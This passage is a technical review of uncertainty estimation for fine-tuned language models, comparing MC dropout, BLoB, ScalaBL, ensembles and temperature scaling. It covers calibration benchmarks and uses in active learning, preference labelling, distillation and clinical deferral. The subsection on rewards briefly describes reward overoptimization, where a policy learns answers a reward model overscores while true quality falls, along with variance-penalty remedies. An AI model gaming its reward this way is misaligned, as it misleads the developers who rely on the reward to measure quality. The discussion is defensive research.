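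BLoB (Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation by Backpropagation), which Wang and colleagues introduced the same year, learns the noise during fine-tuning. Every entry of the adapter matrix A has a mean and a standard deviation, and each training step samples a new A from the resulting distributions. The training objective rewards a good fit and penalises distance from a Gaussian prior. The noise therefore shrinks where it harms the predictions and can stay large elsewhere.

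ScalaBL reduces the number of random quantities. For an adapter of rank r, it computes

y = Wx + B · diag(s) · Ax

where s contains r random numbers with learned means and standard deviations. Doyle's BayesLoRA applies dropout to the same r entries of Ax, whereas ScalaBL uses continuous noise and lets training choose its size for each entry. On Qwen2.5-7B it adds only 912 parameters to an ordinary adapter, compared with about 1.6 million for BLoB.

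Training-free Bayesianization (TFB) adds Gaussian noise to a trained adapter. It uses binary search to find the largest noise scale that keeps the loss on a chosen dataset within a small tolerance of its original value. Someone who wants to apply dropout to a model trained without it could choose the rate in a similar way.

### Ten passes through Qwen2.5

Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025) introduced ScalaBL in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* and compared it with MC dropout and other methods on six question sets. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B eight times per method and computed probabilities from the logits of the permitted answers. MC dropout used ten passes, BLoB and ScalaBL used ten samples, and the deep ensemble had three adapters.

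The table gives two of their tests. ECE is in percent throughout this section. Winogrande-small has 640 training sentences, each with a blank and two possible ways to fill it. In the chemistry test, they trained the adapters on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, and tested them on university-level questions from MMLU.

| Method | ECE, Winogrande-small | NLL, Winogrande-small | ECE, chemistry | NLL, chemistry |
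|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.14 | 1.94 | 23.29 | 1.53 |
| MC dropout | 20.15 | 1.90 | 23.74 | 1.50 |
| Ensemble of three adapters | 19.06 | 1.33 | 19.49 | 1.29 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 13.32 | 0.55 | 14.31 | 1.11 |
| BLoB | 7.88 | 0.51 | 16.21 | 1.32 |
| ScalaBL | 8.88 | 0.51 | 16.94 | 1.26 |

MC dropout made almost no difference in either test. Without a shift, the average ECE over all six question sets was 10.1 for ordinary fine-tuning, 10.0 for MC dropout, 9.0 for the ensemble and 3.7 for BLoB. The largest improvement from dropout on any set was 0.64 points, no bigger than the typical difference between training runs. On the chemistry test, which has only about 100 questions, Laplace-LoRA had the lowest ECE but also the lowest accuracy, at 48.8 percent compared with 53.0 percent for ordinary fine-tuning.

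The Winogrande result also suggests that individual passes usually repeated the model's answer, even when it was wrong. With MC dropout, the model answered 78.6 percent of the questions correctly. If it was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, or 98.7 percent, which leaves an average probability of 1.3 percent for the rejected answer. A pass that favours the rejected answer must give it a probability of at least 50 percent, so at most 2.6 percent of all passes can have done so. Even if all of those passes fell on questions the model got wrong, about 88 percent of the passes on those questions would still have repeated the mistake. Counting how often the passes change their answer would therefore have missed many errors, although the variance of the margin could still have differed between right and wrong answers.

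Samplawski and colleagues repeated the in-distribution tests on Qwen2.5-32B, with three training runs per method. Ordinary fine-tuning gave better calibration at this larger size, with an average ECE of 5.1. MC dropout left the average at 5.1, lowering the ECE on three question sets and raising it on the other three. The ensemble reduced the average to 4.1 and BLoB to 4.0. On Winogrande-small, ECE was 12.9 for ordinary fine-tuning, 12.2 for MC dropout, 11.2 for the ensemble and 7.5 for BLoB. Laplace-LoRA needed more memory than their 80 GB processor had, so it has no result at this size.

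### Why the masks barely move the average

Softmax explains part of this. A logit margin of 6 gives a probability of 99.75 percent. If dropout masks shift that margin with a standard deviation of 1, the averaged probability is still 99.6 percent. The standard deviation would have to be about 7 to lower the average to 79 percent, which is roughly the model's accuracy on Winogrande-small. At that level, nearly one mask in five would reverse the answer. Temperature scaling also gives 79 percent if the margin is divided by 4.5.

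A dropout rate of 0.1 in an adapter is unlikely to produce that much noise. Suppose the frozen weights contribute 2 to the margin and an adapter contributes 4, as the sum of eight equal products. If the mask acts on these products, the one-layer formula gives a variance of 0.11 × 8 × 0.25 = 0.22, or a standard deviation of 0.47. If the mask instead acts on the adapter's 3,584 inputs, and each contributes equally to the 4, the standard deviation is only 0.02. It would be larger if some of the inputs' contributions cancelled out. Adapters in earlier layers also add noise, but the frozen weights add none.

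Fine-tuning also tends to reduce disagreement between dropout masks. At 5,000 steps with four questions per step, training goes through the 640 sentences of Winogrande-small about 31 times. That many passes can produce large margins and make the answers to the training questions correct under every mask. Nothing in the objective preserves disagreement on new questions. By contrast, BLoB's penalty stops its noise from shrinking to zero unless the data justify it, and also pulls the adapter's mean weights towards zero. Some of BLoB's advantage may therefore come from smaller margins rather than from disagreement between its samples.

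The MC dropout adapters in the *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* also depart from Gal and Ghahramani's derivation. Samplawski and colleagues trained them without weight decay, like the ordinary adapters, and changed only the dropout rate. In the derivation, zero weight decay corresponds to an infinitely wide prior. A fairer test of dropout as a Bayesian method would tune weight decay and the dropout rate together and include dropout rates well above 0.1.

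### Llama 2 under small and large shifts

Results on another model family are similar. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) proposes an adapter whose matrices A and B both depend on smaller random matrices with learned distributions. The paper compares this adapter with other methods on Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on OpenBookQA and tested on data at two distances from it. The smaller shift is to the two ARC sets, which also contain school science questions, and the larger is to MMLU questions on computer science, engineering, law and health. The table shows the ECE averaged over the question sets in each group.

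| Method | OpenBookQA | Smaller shift | Larger shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning with weight decay | 9.8 | 19.0 | 35.5 |
| MC dropout | 8.8 | 18.5 | 35.0 |
| Temperature scaling | 7.2 | 7.9 | 18.2 |
| BLoB | 3.8 | 7.5 | 19.2 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 3.5 | 4.3 | 17.2 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 5.7 | 6.7 | 15.2 |

Under the larger shift, the ordinary model's ECE is more than three times as high as on OpenBookQA, and MC dropout lowers it by only half a point. Lin and colleagues argue that a rescaling fitted after training stops working well when the data change a lot, and that uncertainty built into the weights remains more reliable. Their own adapter has the lowest average ECE under the larger shift. But temperature scaling, the simplest rescaling, still halves the ECE and does slightly better than BLoB, which is trained from start to finish as they recommend. That small lead may be due to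 chance, because temperature scaling's results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 5 points on each of the four subjects.

Some of the baseline figures in this comparison probably don't come from new runs under identical conditions. Lin and colleagues follow the experimental settings of Yang and colleagues, and the Laplace-LoRA results have a standard deviation of exactly zero on every shifted set, which three separate runs would be unlikely to produce. The tests without a shift have a similar problem. Every method is supposed to use the checkpoint with the lowest validation NLL, which should prevent very bad results, yet the ordinary adapter has a test NLL of 2.75 on Winogrande-small, where giving both answers even odds would score 0.69. These baseline adapters were probably trained differently from the new method, perhaps for an earlier paper, which could exaggerate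 the new method's advantage. The comparison between ordinary fine-tuning and MC dropout is safer, because any such difference probably affects both.

Lin and colleagues also tested text longer than a single answer letter. On worked solutions to mathematics problems, with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, MC dropout lowered the ECE from 12.2 to 11.9, compared with 10.7 for temperature scaling and 5.8 for Bayesian-LoRA. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, four dropout passes improved the test NLL per token from 1.75 to 1.70 but raised the ECE from 1.48 to 1.59. On the 5 percent of tokens with the highest entropy, where better uncertainty estimates should help most, dropout slightly worsened the NLL, from 5.16 to 5.19.

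### Question sets with room to improve

The older tests may be a poor way to compare these methods. Samplawski and colleagues built the *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* partly because modern models learn so little from fine-tuning on many of the usual question sets. On ARC-Challenge, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2 to 91.8 percent. Because the model gains hardly any new knowledge to be uncertain about, a method tested there mostly adjusts the model's confidence in answers it could already give.

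The Gym keeps the old question sets and adds others, several with images. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 38.7 to 84.2 percent on Circuit Logic, where the task is to work out whether a Boolean circuit outputs true or false, and from 67.3 to 96.6 percent on SymbolicRegressionQA, where the task is to find the formula behind a plotted curve. Software generates the problems for both sets, so they are less likely than published exam questions to have appeared in the pretraining text. All nine methods run in the same framework, with four training runs each, so the comparison is more uniform than one assembled from several papers.

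Few methods beat temperature scaling on the older sets. With Qwen3-8B on OpenBookQA, ordinary fine-tuning had an ECE of 5.6 and MC dropout 6.0. Temperature scaling and BLoB both reached 3.3, and TFB reached 4.1. Temperature scaling needed only one pass per question instead of ten, but the Gym provided many labelled questions for fitting its constant. The Winogrande validation set, for example, has 30,164 questions, far more than any of the training sets in the next comparison. A few hundred labelled examples are usually enough to fit a single number, so a developer with 30,000 would do better to train on most of them.

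Winogrande has training sets of several sizes and one shared test set, so it can show how the amount of training data affects calibration. The table gives the ECE for Qwen3-8B. The second column is calculated from the Gym's usual training length of 5,000 steps, with four questions per step.

| Training questions | Times training repeats each question | Ordinary fine-tuning | MC dropout | Temperature scaling | BLoB |
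|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 125 | 26.4 | 26.1 | 13.2 | 12.6 |
| 640 | 31 | 22.7 | 22.5 | 12.6 | 10.8 |
| 2,558 | 8 | 17.0 | 16.2 | 10.3 | 6.6 |
| 10,234 | 2 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 3.5 |

With the most data, the methods perform similarly, and temperature scaling is slightly worse than doing nothing. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that Bayesian adapters are most useful when training data are scarce, as one would expect of a posterior. But the number of repetitions of the training data falls from 125 to 2 as the training set grows, and heavy repetition is a well-known cause of overconfidence. Stopping earlier on the small sets might have removed much of the overconfidence without any Bayesian method.

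Even with the least data, 160 questions, MC dropout's ECE was only 0.3 points below that of ordinary fine-tuning. Results on Gemma 3, another model family, were mixed. With the 4-billion-parameter version, MC dropout reduced the ECE on Winogrande-small from 31.1 to 29.8 but raised it from 11.6 to 12.3 on SLAKE, a set of yes-or-no questions about medical scans.

### Noisy scans and redrawn circuits

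Changing the school subject is an awkward test of behaviour under distribution shift, because a model's accuracy on a subject such as chemistry depends mainly on what it learned in pretraining. The Gym therefore includes shifts that keep the underlying question the same.

Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on clean SLAKE scans and tested it on scans with added random noise. The standard deviation of the noise increased in steps from 1 to 128, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Accuracy fell for every method. At the highest noise level, the average entropy of wrong predictions stayed low for ordinary fine-tuning, with or without weight decay, and was much higher for BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace-LoRA. Temperature scaling was again competitive.

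The paper does not report which group MC dropout fell into. MC dropout's ECE on clean scans was 10.6, against 10.0 for ordinary fine-tuning and 3.2 for temperature scaling, so there is little reason to expect it to be among the cautious methods. High entropy on wrong answers does not prove that a method detected the noise, because a method that lowers its confidence on every question, as temperature scaling does for an overconfident model, will also have higher entropy on the noisy errors. A better measure would be how much each method's entropy rises from the clean to the noisy version of the same scan.

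The other shift changes the notation of Circuit Logic problems. The same circuit can appear as a diagram made of text characters or as a logical formula, and the correct output is the same in both. Adapters trained on diagrams mostly coped with formulas, but adapters trained on formulas did badly on diagrams. These are the results for Qwen3-4B in the harder direction:

| Method | Accuracy on formulas | ECE on formulas | Accuracy on diagrams | ECE on diagrams |
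|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.1 | 2.5 | 61.3 | 26.6 |
| MC dropout | 84.1 | 2.4 | 61.3 | 25.7 |
| Temperature scaling | 84.1 | 2.4 | 61.3 | 29.3 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 84.2 | 2.6 | 61.3 | 24.9 |
| BLoB | 83.1 | 2.3 | 62.5 | 21.4 |
| TFB | 80.9 | 8.6 | 63.5 | 6.4 |

An accuracy of 61.3 percent, with no variation between training runs, almost certainly means that the model had stopped solving the problems and gave the same answer to every diagram, which was correct for 61.3 percent of them. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence with MC dropout was still about 87 percent. Averaging over ten masks lowered that figure by less than one percentage point. The ensemble barely helped either, so separately trained adapters seem to share this error.

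Temperature scaling worsened calibration on diagrams. The model was already well calibrated on formulas, and the fitted constant must have sharpened its predictions slightly, which was the wrong correction for diagrams. TFB was far better calibrated than the other methods on diagrams, but its added noise reduced accuracy on formulas by three points and more than tripled ECE there. TFB lowered confidence on both notations, which improved calibration only on diagrams, where the model performed poorly.

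These results varied with model size in no obvious pattern. With Qwen3-8B, ordinary fine-tuning had an accuracy of 64.5 percent on diagrams and an ECE of 10.8, while MC dropout had an accuracy of 66.9 percent and an ECE of 10.9. BLoB had the highest accuracy at that size (74.0 percent) but a worse ECE, 14.5. ECE does not measure the direction of an error, so it cannot show whether BLoB was too confident or too cautious.

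### Whether disagreement rises on unfamiliar questions

These experiments leave open whether the passes disagree more when a question is unlike the training data. Earlier work on smaller networks gave some reason for optimism about methods that average several versions of a network. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) compared such methods on image, text and advertising data that differed increasingly from the training data. Calibration worsened for all of them, and good calibration on familiar data did not guarantee good calibration on unfamiliar data. As the difference grew, temperature scaling lost much of its advantage and deep ensembles performed best. But those networks were trained from scratch, so their ensembles were probably more varied than ensembles of LoRA adapters.

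The Gym doesn't report the variance across passes directly, but its Brier scores allow a rough estimate. The Brier score of a prediction is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct answer, 0 for the others), summed over the answers. For any set of passes on the same question,

average score of the single passes = score of the averaged prediction + sum of the variances of the probabilities

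where the variances use the divisor T. For example, suppose that two passes give the correct one of two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their scores are 0.02 and 0.50, with an average of 0.26. The averaged prediction of 0.7 scores 0.18. The difference, 0.08, is exactly the variance of the two probabilities, 0.04 for each answer. The amount by which averaging improves the Brier score therefore measures how much the passes disagree.

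The next table applies this to the Qwen3 adapters trained on OpenBookQA. Each number is the ordinary adapter's Brier score minus that of the ensemble or MC dropout. The MMLU columns average over biology, computer science, chemistry, mathematics and physics.

| Model | Ensemble, OpenBookQA | Ensemble, MMLU | MC dropout, OpenBookQA | MC dropout, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.039 | 0.046 | 0.012 | 0.013 |
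| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.005 | 0.030 | −0.002 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.027 | 0.076 | 0.005 | 0.007 |

The ensemble's estimated disagreement is higher on the unfamiliar subjects at every model size. The MC dropout estimate is close to zero on both familiar and unfamiliar subjects, and differs by at most 0.004 between them. A true variance can't be negative, so the negative values for Qwen3-8B show that differences this small are within the estimate's error.

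The estimate is better for the ensemble, whose members are ordinary adapters, than for dropout, because a single masked pass may have a worse Brier score than an ordinary adapter. In that case, the table understates how much the passes disagree. The ensemble's large values for Qwen3-14B are also doubtful. That ensemble was less accurate than a single adapter on all five MMLU subjects, so its members may have differed from the ordinary adapters in some other way. Still, if adapter dropout at a rate of 0.1 produced a strong reaction to unfamiliar subjects, at least one of the five models should have shown some trace of it.

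Even the ensemble's increase could reflect the models' lower confidence on the MMLU questions rather than the unfamiliarity of the material, since lower confidence by itself tends to increase the variance of the probabilities. The entropy of one ordinary pass might rise just as reliably. To separate the two explanations, someone could mix OpenBookQA and MMLU questions, rank them by the variance of the logit margin, and compute the AUROC for picking out the MMLU questions. Ranking them by the entropy of a single ordinary pass would provide the baseline.

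Such a test would also need to distinguish unfamiliar questions from wrong answers. Qwen3-8B with MC dropout answered 85 percent of the MMLU biology questions correctly, so a perfect detector of unfamiliar subjects would mostly raise false alarms there if it were used to predict wrong answers. Inputs that an attacker has altered to mislead a model are a separate problem, because the attacker can also search for changes that keep the uncertainty score low.

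Even a small amount of disagreement can rank questions usefully, since ranking depends only on which questions have more of it. The Gym contains weak evidence for this in its active-learning experiment, where MC dropout chose examples to label about as well as BLoB did, despite being much worse calibrated.

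## Uses in active learning, distillation and decisions to defer

Many uses of an uncertainty score depend only on how it ranks the inputs. Suppose a developer has 1,000 unlabelled questions and can pay to label ten, and MC dropout gives the questions variances between 0.001 and 0.004. The developer can label the ten questions with the highest variances, even though the variances can't be read as probabilities of error. Multiplying every variance by 50, or making any other change that preserves their order, would select the same ten questions.

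Ordinary confidence scores can rank predictions usefully even when they are poorly calibrated. Sengupta and colleagues measured how confidently several small GPT-2 models predicted the next token of reference answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 22 to 34 percent, depending on how the models had been trained. Yet for every model, the error rate fell steadily as the least confident predictions were withheld.

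Dropout variance can also rank inputs in the wrong order. It grows with the size of the activations, so if long questions produce larger activations, the developer may simply be choosing long questions to label. In active learning, three uninformative questions out of ten waste three labels. The error can be more serious in decisions to defer, where a wrong diagnosis that ranks as safe may never be reviewed.

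### Choosing which examples to label

In active learning, a model's own uncertainty decides which examples people label next. The *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* tests this with Qwen3-VL-8B on SymbolicRegressionQA, which offers four possible formulas for each plotted curve. Samplawski and colleagues run the following loop:

1. Label ten questions chosen at random from a pool of 10,000.
2. Train a new adapter from scratch on the labelled questions for 1,000 steps.
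3. Draw 1,000 of the remaining questions at random and score each one.
4. Label the ten with the highest scores, add them to the training set and return to step 2.

MC dropout and the other Bayesian methods use BALD as the score, which measures disagreement among their predictions. A curve that fits two formulas equally well should therefore not be chosen just because its predictive entropy is high. Methods that make a single prediction, such as ordinary fine-tuning, have no disagreement to measure, so they use predictive entropy instead.

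Scoring takes longer than any other step, so Samplawski and colleagues score only a sample of the pool. With ten passes per question, each round needs 10,000 stochastic passes to choose ten questions to label, which makes sense only if labels are expensive.

When NLL was measured on separate test questions after each round, all the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA did better than the single-prediction methods. ScalaBL did especially well, and the deep ensemble and TFB were also strong. MC dropout was about level with BLoB, which is surprising because it was far behind BLoB in the calibration tests.

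The experiment can't establish whether MC dropout ranks questions well despite its poor calibration, because each method both chooses its own training questions and makes its own predictions on the test. A less overconfident method could get a lower NLL even if its chosen questions were no better than random ones. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that ScalaBL did well because its small number of random quantities limits overfitting, which has nothing to do with choosing questions.

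This confusion may hide a strength of MC dropout. Its NLL is usually much worse than BLoB's when training data are scarce, so it may have matched BLoB here by choosing better questions. A cleaner test would train the same kind of ordinary adapter on the questions each method chose and on a random selection of the same size. Samplawski and colleagues describe no random selection beyond the first ten questions. The result may also not hold at other adapter ranks. In summarizing their tests at other ranks, some of which involved active learning, they write that BLoB and ScalaBL strongly outperform MC dropout.

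### Choosing which answers people compare

Labels are particularly expensive when they record human preferences. To make a language model more helpful, developers often show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. A reward model learns from these comparisons to give each answer a number r, and the probability that people prefer answer y to answer y′ is

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

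Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The implicit reward is proportional to log(π(y)/π₀(y)), apart from a constant that is the same for all answers to a prompt. Here π(y) is the probability that the model gives the answer y, and π₀(y) is the probability it gave before this training.

In *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023) use dropout to choose which comparisons to pay for. They start from a rule for simpler problems, which selects the prompt whose answers have the largest gap between the highest upper bound on reward and the highest lower bound.

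Suppose a prompt has two answers with estimated rewards of 2 and 1, both uncertain by 0.2. The highest upper bound is 2.2 and the highest lower bound is 1.8, so the difference is 0.4. If the second answer is uncertain by 1.5, its upper bound rises to 2.5 and the difference to 0.7, because it might be the better answer. But if the second answer's estimated reward is −3, the same uncertainty leaves the difference at 0.4, because the rule ignores uncertainty about answers that have no chance of being the best.

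Mehta and colleagues prove that the rule finds good answers efficiently when a classical statistical method supplies the bounds. The proof requires bounds that contain the true value with high probability. Dropout does not guarantee this, so the language-model version relies on experiments. In tests on GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B with four datasets, they report improvements of up to a little over 13 percent compared with other ways of choosing what to label on a limited budget. Their method also did better at avoiding made-up answers to questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. These results are better evidence than the Gym's that dropout can help choose what to label, because they compare ways of choosing data for the same kind of training.

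### Rewards that a model can exploit

Uncertainty about rewards also matters when a developer trains a language model to score highly on a reward model. The language model can learn to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly, so the estimated reward rises while the true quality falls. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) describes a common remedy, which is to score each answer with several reward models and reduce its reward in proportion to the variance of the scores. Several dropout passes through one reward model could replace the separate models.

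*RewardUQ* (2026) tests the dropout approach. Like Mehta and colleagues, it places a single dropout layer just before the output matrix of a language model trained with DPO. Each mask gives an answer a slightly different implicit reward. The mean over the masks is the estimated reward, and the standard deviation, multiplied by a constant, sets the width of an interval around it. The model was trained with the same kind of masks, unlike models where dropout is applied only after training, but the masks act only on the final vector.

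The paper calls a comparison confident if the intervals of the two answers do not overlap, and summarises each method in one score:

score = C₁ / (R + 0.2·W) − C₀ / (W + 0.2·R)

R and W are the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and C₁ and C₀ are how many of each are confident. Suppose a model predicts 80 of 100 preferences correctly and is confident in 60 of the correct predictions and 5 of the wrong ones. Its score is 60/84 − 5/36, or 0.58. If all the intervals had zero width, every prediction would be confident and the score would be 80/84 − 20/36, or 0.40. The score depends on the width of the intervals, so a good ranking is not enough for a high score.

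The intervals also have the same problem as raw logits, which can shift together. If the masks raise and lower both rewards together, the intervals can overlap widely even though the same answer scores higher by the same margin every time. *RewardUQ* addresses a related problem in ensembles, where each member can add a different constant to all its rewards without affecting the training loss, with a penalty that keeps the rewards near zero.

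The experiments used models trained on three preference datasets with between 62,000 and 273,000 comparisons and tested on RewardBench, a standard collection of preference judgments. No method was consistently best. When training started from ordinary Qwen3 models, MC dropout and an ensemble of LoRA adapters scored higher than two methods that add a small reward predictor to a frozen model. Those two methods did much better when they started from a model already trained to judge answers. One of them, a Bayesian linear layer, had the best score in most settings.

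*RewardUQ* attributes the advantage of MC dropout and the adapter ensemble to fine-tuning more of the model, so that advantage isn't evidence that dropout measures uncertainty especially well. The methods were also similarly calibrated, with ECEs below 10 percent, partly because the selection of settings excluded badly calibrated versions. MC dropout needed so much computing that it was tested only on models of at most 4 billion parameters. The paper did not train a language model against any of these rewards, so it doesn't show whether dropout would stop a model from exploiting them.

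### Filtering what a teacher passes on

In distillation, a small student model learns to match the token probabilities of a larger teacher. If the teacher is wrong, the student learns the error, and it may lose a correct answer it already had. Sengupta and colleagues' method, CaRE-KD, uses dropout to decide when the student should ignore the teacher. The filter skips an update if two conditions hold:

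- the teacher's BALD score is above a chosen quantile of its own recent scores
- the student's BALD score is below the same quantile of its own recent scores

Suppose the quantile is the median, which is 0.15 for the teacher and 0.05 for the student. If the teacher scores 0.20 on a batch of text and the student scores 0.03, the filter skips the batch. If the student scores 0.08 instead, training goes ahead because the student is uncertain too. The filter compares each model's score only with that model's own scores, because the same dropout rate can produce much larger scores in one network than in another. Three passes per batch were enough for strong results, since a mistake leads to only one skipped or unnecessary update out of thousands.

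The filter works with any training objective. Sengupta and colleagues tried it with five, which penalise differences between student and teacher in different ways. Forward KL, the usual choice, trains the student to cover every token that is likely under the teacher. Reverse KL trains it to avoid tokens that are unlikely under the teacher, which concentrates its probability on fewer tokens. Skewed reverse KL and α–β divergence are fixed variations on these two. CaRE, their own objective, switches between forward and reverse KL at each token, depending on whether the teacher or the student is more confident in a single pass.

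The table shows how much the filter changed the average ROUGE-L on four sets of instructions. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Objective | GPT2-base | GPT2-large | OPT-125M | Gemma-2-2B | OpenLLaMA-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −0.05 | −0.38 | −0.18 | −3.91 | −0.25 |
| Reverse KL | +1.14 | −0.28 | +0.58 | −0.30 | −0.04 |
| Skewed reverse KL | +0.72 | +0.41 | +0.52 | +1.48 | −0.26 |
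| α–β divergence | +0.88 | +0.15 | −0.11 | +3.08 | +0.99 |
| CaRE | +0.90 | +0.46 | +1.42 | +2.90 | +0.73 |

The filter helped every student trained with CaRE and hurt every student trained with forward KL. Sengupta and colleagues report p < 0.001 for the improvement with CaRE, but that test treats each student's four results as independent. Averaging each student's results before testing gives a p-value of about 0.04.

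The losses with forward KL are hard to reconcile with the explanation that the filter helps by removing unreliable teaching. Sengupta and colleagues argue that forward KL is the objective most exposed to an unreliable teacher, because it makes the student copy even the teacher's improbable guesses, so the filter should have helped it most. The filter may instead work partly by reducing the number of updates, since the best results came from skipping 50 to 70 percent of the batches. Their ablations vary how many batches the filter skips, and when, but not how it chooses them. Skipping the same number at random would show how much BALD contributes.

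Sengupta and colleagues also tested whether the filter picks out false statements. GPT-5-Mini rated the factual accuracy of the OpenLLaMA-7B teacher's answers from 0 to 100. The ratings averaged 25.2 where the filter rejected the teacher and 28.6 elsewhere (one-sided p = 0.06). A second comparison gave p = 0.26. The difference is in the expected direction, but neither test establishes a link between high BALD and false statements, and Sengupta and colleagues do not claim one. They base their argument on the accuracy of the finished students, where the evidence is mixed. Students trained with CaRE had higher average factuality ratings than those trained with skewed reverse KL for three of the five model pairs, and lower ratings for the other two.

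### Recognising training files

Uncertainty may also help identify which books a developer used to train a language model. *As If We've Met Before* proposes a system for this called CopyCheck. The investigator starts with 50 suspected books, some of which the model was trained on, and 50 books published after the model's release. CopyCheck cuts all 100 into 512-word passages and fine-tunes the model to output 1 for passages from suspected books and 0 for the rest.

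Some of the suspected books are new to the model. They resemble the books labelled 0 but are labelled 1, so they should be harder for the model to classify than the books it has seen. The paper compares how well MC dropout, BLoB and an ensemble of ten adapters reveal this difference, using ten predictions per passage from each method.

This comparison uses aleatoric uncertainty, the average of p(1 − p) over the predictions, where p is the probability of answering 1. It doesn't measure disagreement between the predictions. The coin prompt would score 0.25 and the organist prompt only 0.09, the reverse of their order under BALD. If all ten passes agree, one pass gives the same value.

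When ten of the 50 suspected books were new to the model, all three methods distinguished the new books well from those it had seen after one round of training. Aleatoric uncertainty was close to zero on passages the model had seen and sometimes above 0.2 on the others. With 40 new books, MC dropout and BLoB still worked about as well, but the ensemble did worse, and after three rounds of training its values for the two groups were nearly identical. BLoB performed best throughout. MC dropout and BLoB each took about 15 minutes to fine-tune, and the ensemble took 150.

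The complete system combines 13 measures from each method, including several of disagreement, and sorts the books into two clusters. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on seen and unseen books, was 90.1 percent on LLaMA 7B and 91.6 percent on LLaMA 2 7B. Older methods based on token probabilities scored between 50.6 and 54.6 percent. But those methods did not use a model fine-tuned on the labelled passages, so the comparison does not isolate the value of uncertainty. One ordinary pass through the same fine-tuned classifier would be a better baseline, and might do nearly as well.

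Publication dates are another possible explanation, because all the unseen books are newer than the model and a classifier could learn to recognise recent books instead of unfamiliar ones. The paper also reports a test on scientific papers, in which the unseen papers date from 2023 and the seen ones from either 2018 or 2022. Average accuracy was almost the same for both years, at 83.8 and 84.1 percent. This makes a large effect of age less likely, but the seen papers are still older than the unseen ones. A stronger test would use seen and unseen texts from the same year.

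### Deferring to a person or another test

Doyle's suggestion that an AI agent should ask a person when dropout variance is high has a close counterpart in medicine. In *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026), Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues gave an agent based on GPT-5.1 the results of a chest X-ray classifier. For each of eight findings, such as an enlarged heart, the agent could accept the classifier's result or escalate, for example by ordering a scan or asking a radiologist to look again. Dropout ran only in the classifier, an image network with about 21 million parameters, so the experiment concerns how a language model uses another network's uncertainty rather than its own.

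Hauke and colleagues trained versions of an X-ray classifier on between 0.1 and 100 percent of 137,593 images. The classifier made one ordinary prediction and 30 stochastic passes at a dropout rate of 0.1. More training data lowered the standard deviation across passes at every stage of training, so dropout uncertainty can shrink with more data in a real network, though theory does not guarantee it. The standard deviation also rose when the network began to overfit.

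They then tested whether dropout adds information to ordinary confidence, a comparison missing from Doyle's test of BayesLoRA. Ranking the classifier's predictions by confidence alone detected errors with an AUROC of 0.74, and adding the dropout standard deviation raised this to 0.77. The gain was small, at 0.023 before rounding, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.014 to 0.033. If each pair contains one wrong and one correct prediction, this means about 23 more pairs ranked correctly in every 1,000.

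How the information was presented made a larger difference. Some versions of the agent received the raw numbers, while others received a flag marking each finding as normal or elevated risk. A simple statistical model, fitted to cases with known answers, set the flag. The agent escalated 63 percent of the classifier's errors when it received the prediction and the dropout uncertainty as raw numbers, and 79 percent when it received a flag based on the same information. A flag based only on the ordinary prediction also helped, raising the rate by 11 percentage points.

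The flag helped most clearly on findings with above-median dropout uncertainty. The agent accepted a wrong result on 8.5 percent of these when it had the raw numbers and on 2.7 percent when it had the flag. Part of this drop came from greater caution, as the agent escalated 84 percent of these findings with the flag and 66 percent with the raw numbers. Escalating that many more at random would have reduced the 8.5 percent to about 4.0 percent, so the flag also improved the agent's choice of which findings to escalate. Both versions had the dropout information, so the drop measures the value of the flag and not of dropout.

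The flag is a practical way to use scores whose size can't be trusted. A standard deviation of 0.03 isn't useful to an agent until someone has checked how often predictions with that value are wrong. That check requires labelled cases like those the system will meet in use, and the threshold may need refitting at another hospital. Hauke and colleagues used 500 cases from a single hospital's collection. GPT-5.1 wrote the requests for advice, and no clinicians judged the agent's decisions.
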